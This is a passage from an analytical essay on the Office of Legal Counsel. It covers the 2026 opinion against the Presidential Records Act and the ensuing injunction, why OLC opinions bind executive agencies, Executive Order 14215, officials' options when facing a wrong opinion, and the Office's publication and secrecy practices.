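That much is ordinary legal work, but Gaiser also says that the Court was wrong. He argues that the justices relied on laws about agency records, which are different, and that keeping records inside the executive branch doesn't protect the President's independence. He dismisses the decision as part of an "ancien regime" of separation-of-powers law, a phrase he takes from a 2017 Supreme Court case about suing officials for damages.

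A federal trial judge must follow a Supreme Court decision even if later cases have made it look outdated. Executive branch lawyers claim some room to interpret the Constitution for themselves, and a President may ask the Court to overrule a decision. But Gaiser told the President that he could stop obeying the statute without waiting for a court to agree.

Gaiser discusses the Office's own precedent in a footnote. In 1978 Lawrence Hammond, one of the Office's deputies, testified to Congress about the bill. He said that Congress had the power to preserve a President's historically valuable papers, and that declaring official papers public property was "not subject to serious challenge". Gaiser says Hammond made the first remark in passing, and notes that he warned of possible constitutional problems in particular cases. Gaiser concludes that the advice "has not withstood the test of time".

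The first part of this argument has some merit, since testimony about a bill is not a signed opinion, and Gaiser says the Office had otherwise never ruled on whether the Act as a whole was constitutional. But the norm gives extra weight to earlier advice that directly addressed the point, and Hammond's did. Hammond's warning about particular cases adds little to the argument, because a law can be constitutional in general and still be unconstitutional in some of its applications.

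The claim that the law has since changed is weaker. Gaiser cites a 1992 appeals court decision that the government owed Nixon compensation for taking his papers, but Nixon had created them when Presidents still owned their papers. The court noted that the 1978 Act raised a separate question because it applied only to future Presidents, who would know the rule before they took office.

### Which precedents counted

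The opinion cites the Office's other work heavily. *Mazars* was about a President's personal financial records, and Gaiser needed it to apply to official ones. He cited an Office opinion from January 8, 2021, in the last two weeks of Trump's first term, that had already extended it to them. His argument about the danger to advisers' candor relied on a 2019 Office opinion concluding that Congress cannot force a President's senior advisers to testify. Judge John Bates had rejected that kind of immunity in 2008, in a case about President Bush's former counsel Harriet Miers, but the Office continued to assert it.

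The Office followed its precedents where they protected the President and gave little weight to the one that didn't. It treated historical practice just as unevenly. Gaiser gives great weight to the period before 1974, when Presidents controlled their papers, and almost none to the 48 years in which they obeyed the Act, reasoning that a President's compliance cannot make an invalid law valid. He calls encroachments by Congress a "one-way ratchet", and critics say much the same about executive precedent.

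Gaiser does have precedent for discounting the later period. In 1994 the Office, then under Walter Dellinger, wrote that a President's acquiescence could not legitimize an unconstitutional arrangement. But if acquiescence is such weak evidence, it is hard to see why Congress's long toleration of private ownership should show that Congress had no power to end it.

### The critics

Christopher Fonzone, a former head of the Office, examined the opinion in *The Presidential Records Act is Constitutional*, published by Just Security. He points out that the Office had published at least three opinions about the Act, in 2004, 2007 and 2021, without questioning its validity. Gaiser doesn't mention them when he explains why the 1978 advice no longer stands. Those opinions didn't decide the constitutional question, but they suggest that the Office's lawyers under at least two Presidents saw no obvious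 problem with the Act.

Fonzone also finds the attempt to limit the Nixon decision odd in itself, because if Congress has to wait for evidence that a President is destroying records, it will often be too late to save them. He doubts that the Act cripples the presidency, since Presidents have grown more powerful while obeying it. He accepts that the Office sometimes finds statutes unconstitutional, but he knows of no other opinion in which it reached such a broad conclusion against both a binding Supreme Court decision and the executive branch's own long-held view.

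Shaub thinks the opinion breaks the norm on precedent "with barely a shrug", and adds that the Justice Department itself had urged the Supreme Court to uphold the law in 1977. He also thinks the opinion depends on confusing disclosure with preservation. Almost all its historical examples are about Congress demanding papers from a sitting President, but the Act makes a sitting President keep his papers, not release them to the public. This is a strong point, because Washington's right to withhold a letter from Congress in 1792 is little evidence that he could have burned it.

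Point of Order's *OLC's Attack on the Presidential Records Act* (2026) notes that the Office cited no court decision, scholarship or earlier executive opinion that reached the same conclusion about Congress's powers. A new argument can be correct, but the norm on precedent exists largely to make lawyers suspicious of new arguments that suit their client.

There is some evidence that the client had decided the question before it asked for the opinion. The Freedom of the Press Foundation (2026), one of the groups that sued, alleges that the White House decided the Act was unconstitutional and then asked for an opinion "to that effect". *Records Retention Policy* (Warrington, 2026), the White House Counsel's memorandum to staff, gives this some support. Warrington wrote that his office had asked the Office of Legal Counsel to review the Act "because" Congress never had the power to pass such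 a law. However, he wrote this the day after the opinion came out, so he may only have been describing the request in light of the answer.

### The Department's defense and the injunction

Warrington told staff to keep e-mails and papers related to their work, and forbade them to take records when they left. The main change was to text messages, which staff needed to keep only if they contained the sole record of a decision or other unique information. The policy covered "staff", and Shaub noticed that it did not mention records kept by the President.

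When historians and watchdog groups sued, the Justice Department argued that nobody had suffered harm because this policy did what the Act required. It also argued that the courts had no power to hear the claims, and defended Gaiser's conclusion on the merits.

The litigators addressed Congress's power over federal property under the Property Clause, which Gaiser had ignored. They also repeated his principle that a law burdening the President can't be necessary and proper, but according to Shaub they cited only Gaiser's opinion for it. An executive precedent can start this way, when an opinion states a principle with no authority behind it and the Department's lawyers cite that opinion as authority a few weeks later.

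Judge Bates of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, a George W. Bush appointee, ruled on May 20 in *American Historical Association v. Trump* (2026) that the Act was likely constitutional on two separate grounds.

The first was the Property Clause, which refers to "Territory or other Property". The Department had argued in its briefs that this meant land and similar things. Bates answered that the Supreme Court had applied the clause to electricity and wild animals. The harder question was whether a President's papers were federal property, given that Presidents had owned them for so long. Bates reasoned that the government generally owns what its officials produce at work. Congress had left presidential papers alone but had never given up the right to claim them, and when it claimed them in 1978, it did so only for future Presidents.

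This part of the ruling is probably the most open to attack, because if the government always had a dormant claim to these papers, it is strange that Congress kept paying for them. But Bates argued, as a fallback, that even if a President does own his papers, Congress can take private property for public use as long as it pays for it.

His other ground was Congress's power to pass laws necessary and proper for running the government. Congress has long used it to regulate officials' conduct, for example by banning them from asking one another for political donations. Bates wrote that the Office's opinion mentioned neither ground. This is slightly unfair, because Gaiser did discuss whether the Act helps the President carry out his powers, though not whether Congress may use its necessary and proper power to keep officials honest.

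The Department offered no evidence of how compliance burdened the President, and Bates thought the White House had weakened its own case by voluntarily adopting similar rules. In rejecting Gaiser's position, Bates also cited the Office's 1978 testimony, which Gaiser had put aside in a footnote, and nearly fifty years of compliance. He called them "not dispositive" but "illuminating".

The groups that sued argued that the 1977 decision settled the separation-of-powers question, and the Department wanted to extend *Mazars*. Bates held that neither case controlled, because the 1978 Act differed from both the Nixon law and a subpoena. So Gaiser could reasonably say that the 1977 decision was distinguishable. That makes it harder to understand why he also called the decision wrong, unless he doubted that the distinction would be enough to win.

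American Oversight, one of the groups that sued, says in *Judge Grants Emergency Order Blocking Trump Administration From Disregarding Presidential Records Act* (2026) that the injunction covers the White House Office, the National Security Council, the U.S. DOGE Service and the President's advisers. Bloomberg Government's *White House Officials Must Comply with Presidential Records Act* also lists the offices of the President and Vice President and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

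Bates's order does not personally cover President Trump or Vice President Vance, as courts generally won't tell a President how to carry out his official duties. If Trump passes a record to his staff, they have to keep it. But the order doesn't protect a note that he writes and tears up himself, even though Bates had found a substantial risk that such records were being lost.

Bates also refused to issue orders against the Justice Department and the National Archives. He thought the groups probably couldn't sue the Department over the opinion, because the opinion didn't itself require any agency to act. The injunction therefore stops White House staff from acting on the opinion but leaves it in place as a precedent of the Office. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Historical Association v. Trump* lists the case as ongoing.

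### The August 2026 opinion on private advisers

Four months after discarding its 1978 advice, the Office issued the opinion on whether executive privilege can cover a President's conversations with people outside the government. Critics say this opinion relies mainly on the Office's own earlier ones.

Relying on the Office's earlier opinions appears to be what the norm requires, and an opinion that ignored its earlier work on privilege would also deserve criticism. But privilege questions seldom reach a judge, so those earlier opinions can show only that the Office has been consistent. If no court has tested the original claim, later opinions that repeat it may be no more reliable than the first.

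The April and August opinions together look bad for the Office, because it dropped a precedent that limited the President and built on precedents that favored him. But two opinions in one year can't prove a general pattern, and the earlier opinions on privilege may be better reasoned than Hammond's testimony. An opinion in which the Office told the current White House no because precedent required it would be better evidence that the norm still restrains the Office.

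## Why the Office's opinions bind the executive branch

Agency lawyers normally treat a signed opinion from the Office as settling the legal question, even if they argued the other side and still think they were right. The Office's precedents would matter far less without that practice. But the source of the duty to obey is hard to identify. No statute generally requires agencies to follow the opinions, and Attorneys General long disagreed about whether agencies had to.

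### Whom an opinion binds

| Who | Must they follow an opinion? |
|---|---|
| Agencies whose heads the President can dismiss at will | Yes, by convention |
| Agencies whose heads have job protection | Yes, if they agreed in writing to follow it. Since February 2025 the President has claimed the power to bind them without an agreement |
| The Attorney General | No. The Office uses power that the Attorney General delegates, so the Attorney General can overrule it |
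| The President | No |
| Courts | No, though judges often give an opinion some weight |
| Congress | No |

The President's exemption from the Office's opinions lets him reach his own conclusion about what the law means, but he must still obey the law.

Judges also decide legal questions for themselves. In 1940 Robert Jackson, as Attorney General, signed an opinion that came before the Supreme Court ten years later, when he was a justice. *Are Even Torturers Immune from Suit?* (Pines, 2008) recounts that Jackson called his own opinion "as foggy as the statute" it interpreted and voted with the majority against it.

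The Court has expected more obedience from officials. In *Smith v. Jackson* (1918) it ruled against the auditor of the Panama Canal Zone, who had deducted rent from a judge's salary although the Attorney General had advised that the auditor had no power to do so. The justices thought the opinion should have settled the matter for him. Pines, a CIA lawyer when he wrote, reads the case as acknowledging that opinions bind officials even though they don't bind courts. But the justices also agreed with the Attorney General about the law, and the lower courts had already ruled against the auditor, so the case leaves open what he should have done if the opinion had been wrong.

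### How advice became binding

The first Attorneys General wrote as if the recipient could decline their advice. In 1792 Edmund Randolph, answering a question about the arrest of the Dutch ambassador's servant, offered some of his points "for your consideration". In 1798 Charles Lee told the Secretary of War that he did not think it reasonable to withhold certain land certificates, and suggested issuing them. Clarke and Epps found that opinions of this period typically "recommended" a course of action.

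Attorneys General took a firmer tone in the 1840s. In an 1849 opinion on travel payments to senators, Attorney General Reverdy Johnson declared the question closed for his office and the Treasury because one of his predecessors had "adjudicated" it. In another opinion that year, which Garrison quotes, Johnson conceded that the Judiciary Act did not specify what effect the Attorney General's advice should have. But he believed the government had always followed it, and he thought the practice "should be considered as law". Caleb Cushing, Attorney General in 1854, justified the practice by arguing that an officer who went against an opinion would seem to be defying the law, and that the government could hardly do its business without uniform rules.

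Not every Attorney General agreed. In 1882 President Chester Arthur asked Benjamin Brewster whether the Interior Department should carry out an earlier opinion that some of its staff were reluctant to follow. Brewster replied that his duty ended when he gave an opinion, which was "advisory only". He had no control over what the department head did with it, and thought it would be improper even to comment.

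William Moody took the opposite view in 1904, calling the Attorney General's opinions "controlling and conclusive" unless an authoritative court decision contradicted them. Yet in 1911 George Wickersham refused to tell the Interior Department whether some land counted as "Indian country" under a statute, because he thought that was a question for judges. The Office now regularly answers such questions.

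In 1918 President Woodrow Wilson issued Executive Order 2877, which told the departments and agencies concerned to treat the Attorney General's legal rulings as binding. It is unclear whether the order remained in force after the wartime statute it was based on expired. In 1934 Attorney General Homer Cummings was still insisting that the executive branch should follow the Attorney General's opinions, after the Comptroller General, who audits federal spending, announced that he would not follow one.

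President Jimmy Carter's 1979 Executive Order 12146, which sends legal disputes between agencies to the Attorney General, is more limited than Wilson's order. It applies only when the agencies can't settle a dispute themselves and no statute assigns it to someone else. The Office, which handles these disputes for the Attorney General, told a federal court that it knew of no case in which it had declined a request to resolve one, according to a ruling reproduced by FindLaw. Because the order covers only disputes, it can't explain why an agency that isn't in one should follow an opinion.

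The Office's 2005 memorandum fills that gap by calling its opinions controlling, and its 2010 memorandum extends the term to all its advice. At least until 2025, the broadest modern statement of the Office's authority was therefore one it had written for its own staff.

Clarke and Epps conclude that the executive branch gradually "invented" the binding opinion. But Randolph Moss, the former head of the Office who set out the best view standard, wrote in 2000 that agencies had treated the opinions as conclusive since at least the time of William Wirt, who became Attorney General in 1817. In his view, the government had never needed to decide whether the law required agencies to follow the opinions, because they did so anyway.

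The 1882 exchange is a problem for Moss, because it shows officials hesitating to follow an opinion and an Attorney General declining to insist. But one episode doesn't prove that agencies often disobeyed. Johnson and Cushing both reported that the government's practice was to follow the opinions, although they had an obvious interest in saying so. Agencies probably followed most of the opinions from early on, before the idea arose that they had to.

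### Four arguments for binding force

The statutory argument is the weakest. The Judiciary Act required the Attorney General to give "advice and opinion", and dictionaries of the time generally defined an opinion as a belief or sentiment. The Constitution uses the same word when it lets the President require written opinions from department heads, and nobody thinks that one department head's opinion binds another. Clarke and Epps also point to section 513 of title 28, under which the military departments send legal questions to the Attorney General "for disposition". Congress apparently knew how to give the Attorney General power to settle legal questions, and did so only for the military.

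A better argument begins with the President's control of the executive branch. If he can tell a department how to read a statute, he can presumably tell it to accept the Attorney General's reading. This argument works when he has given that instruction. But until 2025, no order that was clearly in force told agencies to follow every opinion. Clarke and Epps give the example of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, an independent agency that insures bank deposits. They find nothing in Carter's order that would bind the agency to the Office's 1996 survey of the separation of powers, which didn't arise from a dispute.

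Presidential control is also harder to invoke when Congress has assigned a decision to a particular official. Congress may have wanted that official's judgment, including her judgment about what the statute she administers means. Brewster's answer in 1882 rested on a similar idea, that the matter was for the department head to decide.

The argument from convention is that everyone has accepted the practice for so long that it has become part of the job. In 2015 Karl Thompson, then acting head of the Office, called its opinions binding "by custom and practice". This describes well why agencies comply, but it is circular as a justification, because the only reason it gives officials for keeping up the custom is that their predecessors did. The custom also grew partly because Attorneys General kept asserting it, and Clarke and Epps raise the possibility that the Justice Department wanted more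 power, as bureaucracies often do. The custom may not last, either. Renan thinks the formal binding opinion had only "a brief heyday" before less formal ways of settling legal questions became prominent again.

Griffin Bell, Carter's Attorney General, argued that the executive branch should take a single, coherent position on a legal question, and that the constitutional guarantees of due process and equal protection probably require it. In 1978 he counted 15,673 government lawyers outside the Justice Department, over whom he had almost no control except through pending lawsuits. If each agency followed its own lawyers, two people in the same position could get different treatment under the same statute, depending on which agency handled their case. Agencies can also disagree about a single action. If the Labor Department thinks a statute lets it share a database with the contractor and the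 Treasury thinks the statute forbids this, one department has to give way, because the data can't be both shared and withheld.

The main objection is that if the Office misinterprets a statute, the mistake spreads to every agency. If agencies interpreted the statute separately, some would probably get it wrong, but not necessarily all. Separate readings also reveal disagreements, which is often how lawyers discover that an argument is weak. And the need for one answer doesn't show that the Office should provide it, since the White House Counsel or the agency that knows the statute best could do so.

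This argument still holds up better than the others, because the objection is mostly about how the Office should reach and revise its answers. Agencies can argue their positions before the Office issues an opinion and ask it to reconsider afterwards, while still acting on the same reading in the meantime. The argument is strongest when agencies disagree or share responsibility for a statute, and weak for a general survey of constitutional law that no agency requested. It is also incomplete without the argument about presidential control, since somebody has to choose who gives the single answer, and the President is the obvious person to do it.

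An opinion from the Office can settle what agencies will do even when it is wrong about the law, so the President and the Attorney General need a way to overrule it.

### The District of Columbia voting bill

In 2009 Congress was considering a bill to give the District of Columbia a voting member of the House of Representatives. Under the Constitution, the people of "the several States" choose the members of the House, and the District is not a state. Supporters relied on a different clause, which lets Congress legislate for the District "in all Cases whatsoever". The Office had concluded in 2007, under President Bush, that an earlier version of the bill was unconstitutional. Its lawyers reached the same conclusion under President Obama in an unpublished opinion.

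Attorney General Eric Holder supported the bill. According to an April 2009 Washington Post report, he asked the Solicitor General's office whether it could defend the bill in court if Congress passed it, and the lawyers there thought they could. Holder rejected the Office's conclusion, and his spokesman said Holder had determined for himself that the bill was constitutional.

Holder was entitled to override the Office, because it was using his authority. But he asked the Solicitor General only whether the Department could defend the bill. The Department defends statutes on any reasonable argument, so the lawyers there could honestly say yes while believing that the bill was unconstitutional. Their answer is therefore weak evidence of the best view of the law. The override was proper if Holder studied the question and sincerely disagreed with the Office, but if he sought a second opinion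 because he disliked the first, he applied a weaker standard to a bill he favored.

The practical damage was small because the bill never became law and nobody acted on Holder's view. The way he rejected the Office's answer is more worrying. The public learned of it from a newspaper, and Holder published no legal explanation to compare with the Office's. The 2007 opinion is still in the Office's published series, so an agency lawyer who looked up the question there would find the answer that the Attorney General had rejected.

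### The Libya decision

President Obama's decision on Libya in 2011 is the best-known case of a President acting against the Office's apparent view. The Office had approved the start of the air campaign in a signed opinion of April 1. When the campaign reached the War Powers Resolution's sixty-day limit, Obama adopted Bauer and Koh's theory that the bombing did not count as "hostilities". Goldsmith notes in *Executive Branch Crisis Lawyering* that the Attorney General was among those who disagreed, but that Obama, as Chief Executive, had the final say.

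Whether Obama formally overruled the Office depends on whether its informal advice binds. The White House gathered the views of several lawyers and apparently never asked the Office for a signed opinion on the question. If only signed opinions bind, he had nothing to overrule. But under the memorandum the Office had adopted the year before, its informal advice is also controlling, and by that measure he overruled its acting head. The difference matters because an open override forces the President to take a position against his own Justice Department. When he collects views and chooses among them, the Office's view looks like one of several.

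Obama's override was riskier than Holder's because Obama was judging the legality of a bombing campaign that he had ordered and wanted to continue, whereas Holder was judging a bill that might never pass. But Obama's administration defended its reasoning in public. In June, it sent Congress a written explanation, and Koh testified before a Senate committee. Many members of Congress were therefore able to attack the theory.

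Both cases fit the convention that the Attorney General and the President may overrule the Office. They also suggest that whoever overrules the Office should explain why the law permits the action and say openly that the Office disagreed, though no rule requires them to do either.

### Executive Order 14215

President Trump signed Executive Order 14215, *Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies*, on February 18, 2025. Most of it increases White House supervision of independent regulatory agencies, such as by requiring them to submit significant regulations for review. Section 7 has the President and the Attorney General, under the President's supervision, provide authoritative interpretations of law for the executive branch, and makes their opinions controlling on all employees in their official work. No employee may present a contrary reading as the position of the United States in a regulation,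 in guidance or in court unless the President authorizes it or the Attorney General does so in writing.

For agencies whose heads the President can already dismiss, much of this restates the convention. But it turns the convention into a written presidential instruction that covers all questions of law, which neither Wilson's order nor Carter's clearly did. For these agencies, the instruction supplies the step that was missing from the argument from presidential control.

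The change is larger for independent agencies. Before the order, they had to follow an opinion only if they had agreed to. Under section 7, they have to follow the President's and the Attorney General's views whether or not they asked for them. The order exempts the Federal Reserve's conduct of monetary policy. Elsewhere, its force depends on whether the Constitution lets the President direct officials whom Congress tried to protect from his control, which an executive order can't settle.

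The Democratic Party's national committees sued over the application of section 7 to the Federal Election Commission, a bipartisan agency that enforces campaign finance law. They feared that a President could now decide how the Commission interprets that law for his own party and its opponents. In June 2025 Judge Amir Ali dismissed the case because the committees had not shown a concrete and imminent injury. He did not decide whether the President could lawfully apply section 7 to the Commission.

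Section 7 also places the President's own legal views alongside the Attorney General's, without requiring any procedure for forming them. The Office normally researches its opinions, has a second reader review them and gives written reasons. The order does not require the President to consult the Office, or even a lawyer, and it does not define what counts as a presidential opinion on a question of law. A signed executive order presumably counts, but it is less clear how an employee should treat a remark at a press conference.

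The order does not mention the Office. The Office gives opinions under authority delegated by the Attorney General, so its signed opinions probably count as the Attorney General's. It is less clear whether its e-mails and telephone advice do. The order may strengthen the Office's position with agencies but weaken it with the White House, since the President can now give a controlling answer without consulting the Office.

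### What an official can do about a wrong opinion

Suppose the Office decides that the Labor Department may share its database with the contractor. A career official at the Treasury has to release the records, but she is convinced that the statute forbids it.

By convention, she should tell the Treasury's lawyers and ask them to seek reconsideration, which the 2010 memorandum allows in appropriate cases. If the Office stands by its opinion, she should release the records or step aside, for the reason Bell gave. The Treasury has already had its chance to argue, and if every official could reopen the question, the opinion would not settle it.

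Her oath weighs against deferring to the Office, though less strongly than people sometimes suggest. Federal officials swear to support and defend the Constitution and to discharge their duties faithfully, but they do not swear loyalty to the President or the Office. An official who helps break the law is still responsible for keeping her oath, even if a lawyer approved what she did. But the oath doesn't settle whose reading of an unclear statute she should follow, and faithful service in a large organization usually includes accepting some decisions she thinks are mistaken. The oath gives her a reason to object and, if she is sure enough, to refuse, though she could lose her job for it.

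Federal agencies may not punish a civil servant for refusing an order that would require her to violate a law. In 2016 a federal appeals court held that this protection covered statutes but not regulations, and in 2017 Congress extended it to rules and regulations. It applies only if the order would actually require a violation, so she may not be protected if she is honestly mistaken. The usual rule in federal employment is to obey first and complain afterwards, and her employer could cite the Office's opinion as strong evidence that the order was lawful. If she refused, her career could depend on a court eventually disagreeing with the Office.

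Reporting the problem is safer than refusing. Whistleblower law protects many disclosures that an employee reasonably believes show a violation, even if she is wrong. Section 7 of the 2025 order forbids her to present her reading of the law as the government's position, but on its face it doesn't stop her from telling a supervisor or an inspector general that she disagrees. Political appointees have much less protection. Trump dismissed Sally Yates, for example, over the travel ban.

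Military law goes further and can require refusal. Service members must obey lawful orders, and courts-martial presume an order is lawful. But obeying an order is no defense to a crime if the soldier knew the order was unlawful, or if a person of ordinary sense and understanding would have known. An order to shoot prisoners is the standard example. Civilian officials have no single equivalent rule, although the criminal law applies to them too and a superior's order generally does not excuse a crime.

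The duty to refuse therefore concerns obvious cases, and the Office mostly gets unclear ones. The database is far from obviously illegal. An opinion can make a doubtful order look less obviously illegal, particularly to someone without legal training, but it shouldn't be able to do this for an act that any sensible person would recognize as a crime.

### Reliance on an opinion as a defense

If our Treasury official releases the records and a court later rules that this was a crime, she will want to say that the Justice Department told her it was legal. Attorneys General have given different impressions of how well that would protect her. Cushing thought in 1854 that officials who followed an opinion were relieved of responsibility for their actions. In 1939 Frank Murphy warned in an opinion on loans by the foreign branches of American banks that his answer "would afford no protection in subsequent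 prosecutions".

The courts have since developed a defense for people who relied on official assurances. In *Raley v. Ohio* (1959), state legislators told witnesses they could refuse to answer incriminating questions, and the state then convicted the witnesses for refusing. The Supreme Court found it unfair to punish people for doing what officials had told them they could do. But Price (2020), in *Reliance on Executive Constitutional Interpretation*, considers it unresolved how far this principle protects officials who relied on the executive branch's view of its own constitutional powers.

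Pines argues that existing law protects employees from civil and criminal liability in virtually every situation where they relied on an opinion, and that it should. He reasons that the opinion comes from the government's highest legal adviser and the employee has to follow it, so the government should bear the consequences if it is wrong. He concedes that officials might distort the facts to get a favorable opinion, or even conspire with the Justice Department to obtain immunity for acts they know are illegal, but he considers these fears overstated. He also says an official might have trouble using a classified or privileged opinion as evidence, though he expects most could overcome this.

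Price, a former attorney-adviser in the Office, takes those fears more seriously. Protecting officials who rely on legal advice encourages them to ask for it, but also gives them a reason to corrupt it. If any signed opinion guaranteed immunity, the executive branch could in effect suspend a criminal statute by writing a memorandum. He weighs that danger against the unfairness of punishing people who trusted official advice, and against the tradition that each branch may interpret the Constitution for itself when doing its own work.

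He proposes a middle position. When the government brings a case against someone who relied on a signed opinion of the Office or the Attorney General, that reliance should be a defense only if the opinion's conclusions were objectively reasonable. Reliance on any other executive directive, including one from the President, should protect the person only if the directive's legal conclusions closely matched past opinions or the court thinks they were correct. In a private lawsuit for damages, relying on the executive branch's view should provide no particular defense.

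Under Price's rule, a court considering the case of an interrogator who relied on the August 2002 interrogation opinion would have to ask whether the opinion's argument was reasonable. The opinion argued that Congress could not apply the torture statute to interrogations ordered by the President, and it left out the leading Supreme Court case. The interrogator probably could not have spotted that omission. Pines would say it is wrong to hold him liable for bad legal work in Washington. Price could reply that a guarantee of immunity would have made the bad legal work more valuable to the people who wanted it. Price seems right about the incentives, but his rule puts a good deal of the risk on people who had little influence over the opinion.

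No court had to choose in that case. In 2005 Congress gave interrogators of suspected terrorists a defense for using officially approved methods if they did not know the methods were unlawful and an ordinary, sensible person would not have known either. In 2009 Holder announced that the Justice Department would not prosecute people who had acted in good faith within its legal guidance. Investigators then looked at interrogators who might have gone beyond the guidance, and closed the last cases in 2012 without charges. In practice, then, the interrogators' protection came largely from Congress and prosecutors' restraint. Price warns that a future administration may be less forgiving, because politics has become more partisan.

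Price's distinction between signed opinions and presidential directives has mattered more since Executive Order 14215 was issued in 2025. A federal statute makes it a crime for officials to commit money that Congress has not provided. During the government shutdown that began in December 2018, the Interior Department kept some national park services running, and Congress's auditors later concluded that it had spent the money illegally. Suppose that in the next shutdown the President, without asking the Office, announces that the Constitution lets him keep the parks open. The order requires park officials to treat his view as controlling. Under Price's proposal, they would have a defense only if earlier opinions closely supported him or a court agreed with him. They would have less protection than if they had followed a signed opinion, although the order would leave them no freer to refuse.

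## Publication and secret opinions

Keeping a legal opinion secret does little harm if officials are free to ignore it, but people outside the government have much more reason to read one that agencies have to follow, because it changes what the government does. Critics call binding opinions that aren't published "secret law". Suppose the Office advises the Labor Department that it may share its database with the contractor, but doesn't publish the opinion. The people whose records are in the database can't learn which reading of the statute now applies to them. Outside lawyers can't point out mistakes in the opinion, and members of Congress who thought they had banned the sharing won't know they need to rewrite the statute.

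Because the Office published its April 2026 opinion on the Presidential Records Act, outside lawyers could find the gap in its reasoning, and historians and watchdog groups could challenge it in court. Suing would have been much harder if the opinion had been kept secret.

### From confidentiality to a presumption of publishing

In his 2005 memorandum, Bradbury assumed that most of the Office of Legal Counsel's opinions are confidential advice to senior officials. The Office would publish an opinion when it was useful to others and confidentiality allowed. Barron reversed this default in his 2010 memorandum, under which the Office presumes that it should publish its significant opinions "fully and promptly".

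The lawyers judge an opinion's significance by its importance to other agencies, the likelihood that the question will return, its historical importance, and its place in the Office's body of precedent. These factors don't include the opinion's effect on people outside the government. But Barron thought prompt publication was especially important when the Office finds a statute unconstitutional and the government stops obeying it, because Congress needs to see the Office's reasons before it can respond to them.

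The exceptions are broad. The Office won't publish an opinion if doing so would reveal classified or sensitive national security information, interfere with law enforcement or break the law. It also withholds opinions to protect the executive branch's internal deliberations or the confidentiality of its relationship with the agencies it advises. Almost any opinion could fall under the confidentiality exception, since all of them are legal advice to a client. If a delay would solve the problem, the Office is supposed to reconsider later, but Barron set no date for that.

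The lawyers who wrote and reviewed an opinion first recommend whether to publish it. A committee of the Office's leaders and at least one career lawyer then makes a preliminary decision. If the committee favors publication, it asks the requester and any other affected agencies whether they see reasons against it before making a final decision. No one in the process is assigned to argue for the public.

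The requester may also have more power over publication than Barron's text gives it. In May 2026 Ryan Watzel, a career lawyer who supervises the Office's responses to public records requests, told a federal court that the Office publishes opinions "with the consent and cooperation" of its clients (*Declaration of Ryan Watzel*, 2026). Barron had told the committee only to ask for clients' views. If the Office now needs consent, an agency can keep an opinion secret by withholding it.

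The best-known estimate of how much the Office withholds is from 2012. The Sunlight Foundation, a group that campaigned for open government, compared the opinions the Office had issued since 1998 with those on its website and found that 201 of 509, or 39%, were missing. No newer count of the same kind seems to have replaced it, probably because the Office doesn't publish a running list of what it withholds. The count doesn't measure importance, so the missing opinions could have been mostly routine answers about pensions or could have included those the public most needed to see. It also leaves out advice given by telephone and e-mail.

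### Advice or working law?

People who want an unpublished opinion usually rely on the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request federal records and sue if an agency refuses. The fifth of the Act's nine exemptions covers internal memoranda that the government could withhold from an opponent in a lawsuit, including confidential legal advice and discussions before a decision.

In 1975 the Supreme Court held that the fifth exemption does not protect an agency's "working law", the rules and reasons the agency actually applies. If an agency expressly adopts a memorandum as the explanation for its decision, it can't withhold that memorandum as part of a private discussion.

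Courts have mostly let the government withhold the Office's opinions, even though they look a lot like working law because agencies treat them as settling the legal question. In *Electronic Frontier Foundation v. Department of Justice* (2014), a digital rights group asked for an opinion about how the FBI could obtain telephone records. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. held that the government could withhold the opinion as advice, because the Office can't make policy for the FBI and the FBI had not adopted the opinion's reasoning as its own.

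*Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (Clayton and Aronoff, 2026), the government's brief in the boat-strikes case, describes how later courts followed this decision. The federal appeals court in New York reached the same result in 2015, when the New York Times sought several opinions. In 2019 the Washington court rejected a watchdog group's broader claim to the Office's formal opinions. According to Clayton and Aronoff, most of these disputes depend on whether the government later did something that removed an opinion's protection.

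Watzel defends the distinction between advice and policy. He writes that the Office tells an agency what it may lawfully do, and the agency chooses among the lawful options or drops the idea. The distinction works fairly well when the Office approves a proposal. If it says the Labor Department may share the database, the department can still decide not to. But if the Office says sharing would be unlawful, the department has no choice left to make. The distinction is also hard to apply when an opinion settles a dispute between two agencies, because one of them has to change its position even if it disagrees with the reasoning.

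The rulings also give agencies a reason not to mention the opinions they follow, since they can usually keep an opinion secret unless they explain themselves in public. On July 16, 2010, the same day he signed the memorandum with the presumption of publishing, Barron signed a secret opinion on killing Anwar al-Awlaki, an American citizen in Yemen whom the government considered an al Qaeda leader. A drone strike killed al-Awlaki in 2011. In 2014 the New York appeals court ordered the government to release much of the opinion, largely because officials had repeatedly defended the legal reasoning in public.

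### The case for confidentiality

The Office's lawyers can't give good advice about a plan unless officials describe it fully, including the parts that may be illegal. Watzel argues that if officials expect outsiders to read the answer, they will share fewer facts, ask for "less detailed oral advice", or not ask at all. Sharing fewer facts or asking for less detailed advice would make the advice worse, and not asking could leave nobody checking whether the plan is legal.

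Barron's memorandum gives the example of an agency that asks about a plan and drops it after the Office says it would be unlawful. If the Office routinely published such answers, officials would be reluctant to ask early, when it is easiest to change course. An official who didn't ask, for fear of being embarrassed by a published answer, might go ahead with the unlawful plan.

Karl Thompson, then acting head of the Office, said in 2015 that agencies were asking for fewer formal opinions because they worried about disclosure. He was in a good position to know, but he also had an interest in keeping the Office's files closed. Agencies also have reason to avoid a formal opinion because the Office might say no and they would have to comply, and Thompson's remark doesn't separate the two motives. Still, his account is believable, especially a year after the al-Awlaki ruling, and it means that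 a strict disclosure rule could leave outsiders with less to read because more of the advice would be oral.

But Barron's example is about a plan the government abandoned. Once the government acts on an approval, the people affected have a much stronger claim to see the legal reasons. The Office could remove sensitive facts and publish the rest, and it could keep refusals of abandoned plans private for some years. Even that would discourage some officials from asking for advice, though officials who wouldn't want the public to read the legal basis for their plans may be the ones who most need to be discouraged.

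The Office has released sensitive advice before. In April 2009 the Justice Department published four interrogation opinions, including the three that Bradbury had signed in May 2005. The Office then reviewed its other withheld records on detention and interrogation. According to *Declaration of David J. Barron*, it located 171 of the 181 documents on an earlier list, gave up its own claim of confidentiality over 101 of them in full, and kept the claim for 68. The documents it released in August 2009 were mostly final advice. This suggests that the Office can separate final advice from the discussion that led to it, though by then a new President had ended the interrogation practices and had little reason to protect the opinions.

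The same declaration shows how secrecy can cause problems inside the government. When the first request arrived, none of the Office's lawyers who handled such requests had the clearances to read the documents. Lawyers from the CIA, which had received much of the advice, therefore searched the Office's files and decided which records fell within the request. Nobody made a set of copies because the material was too sensitive, so four years later the Office's lawyers spent weeks going through safe drawers to find it again.

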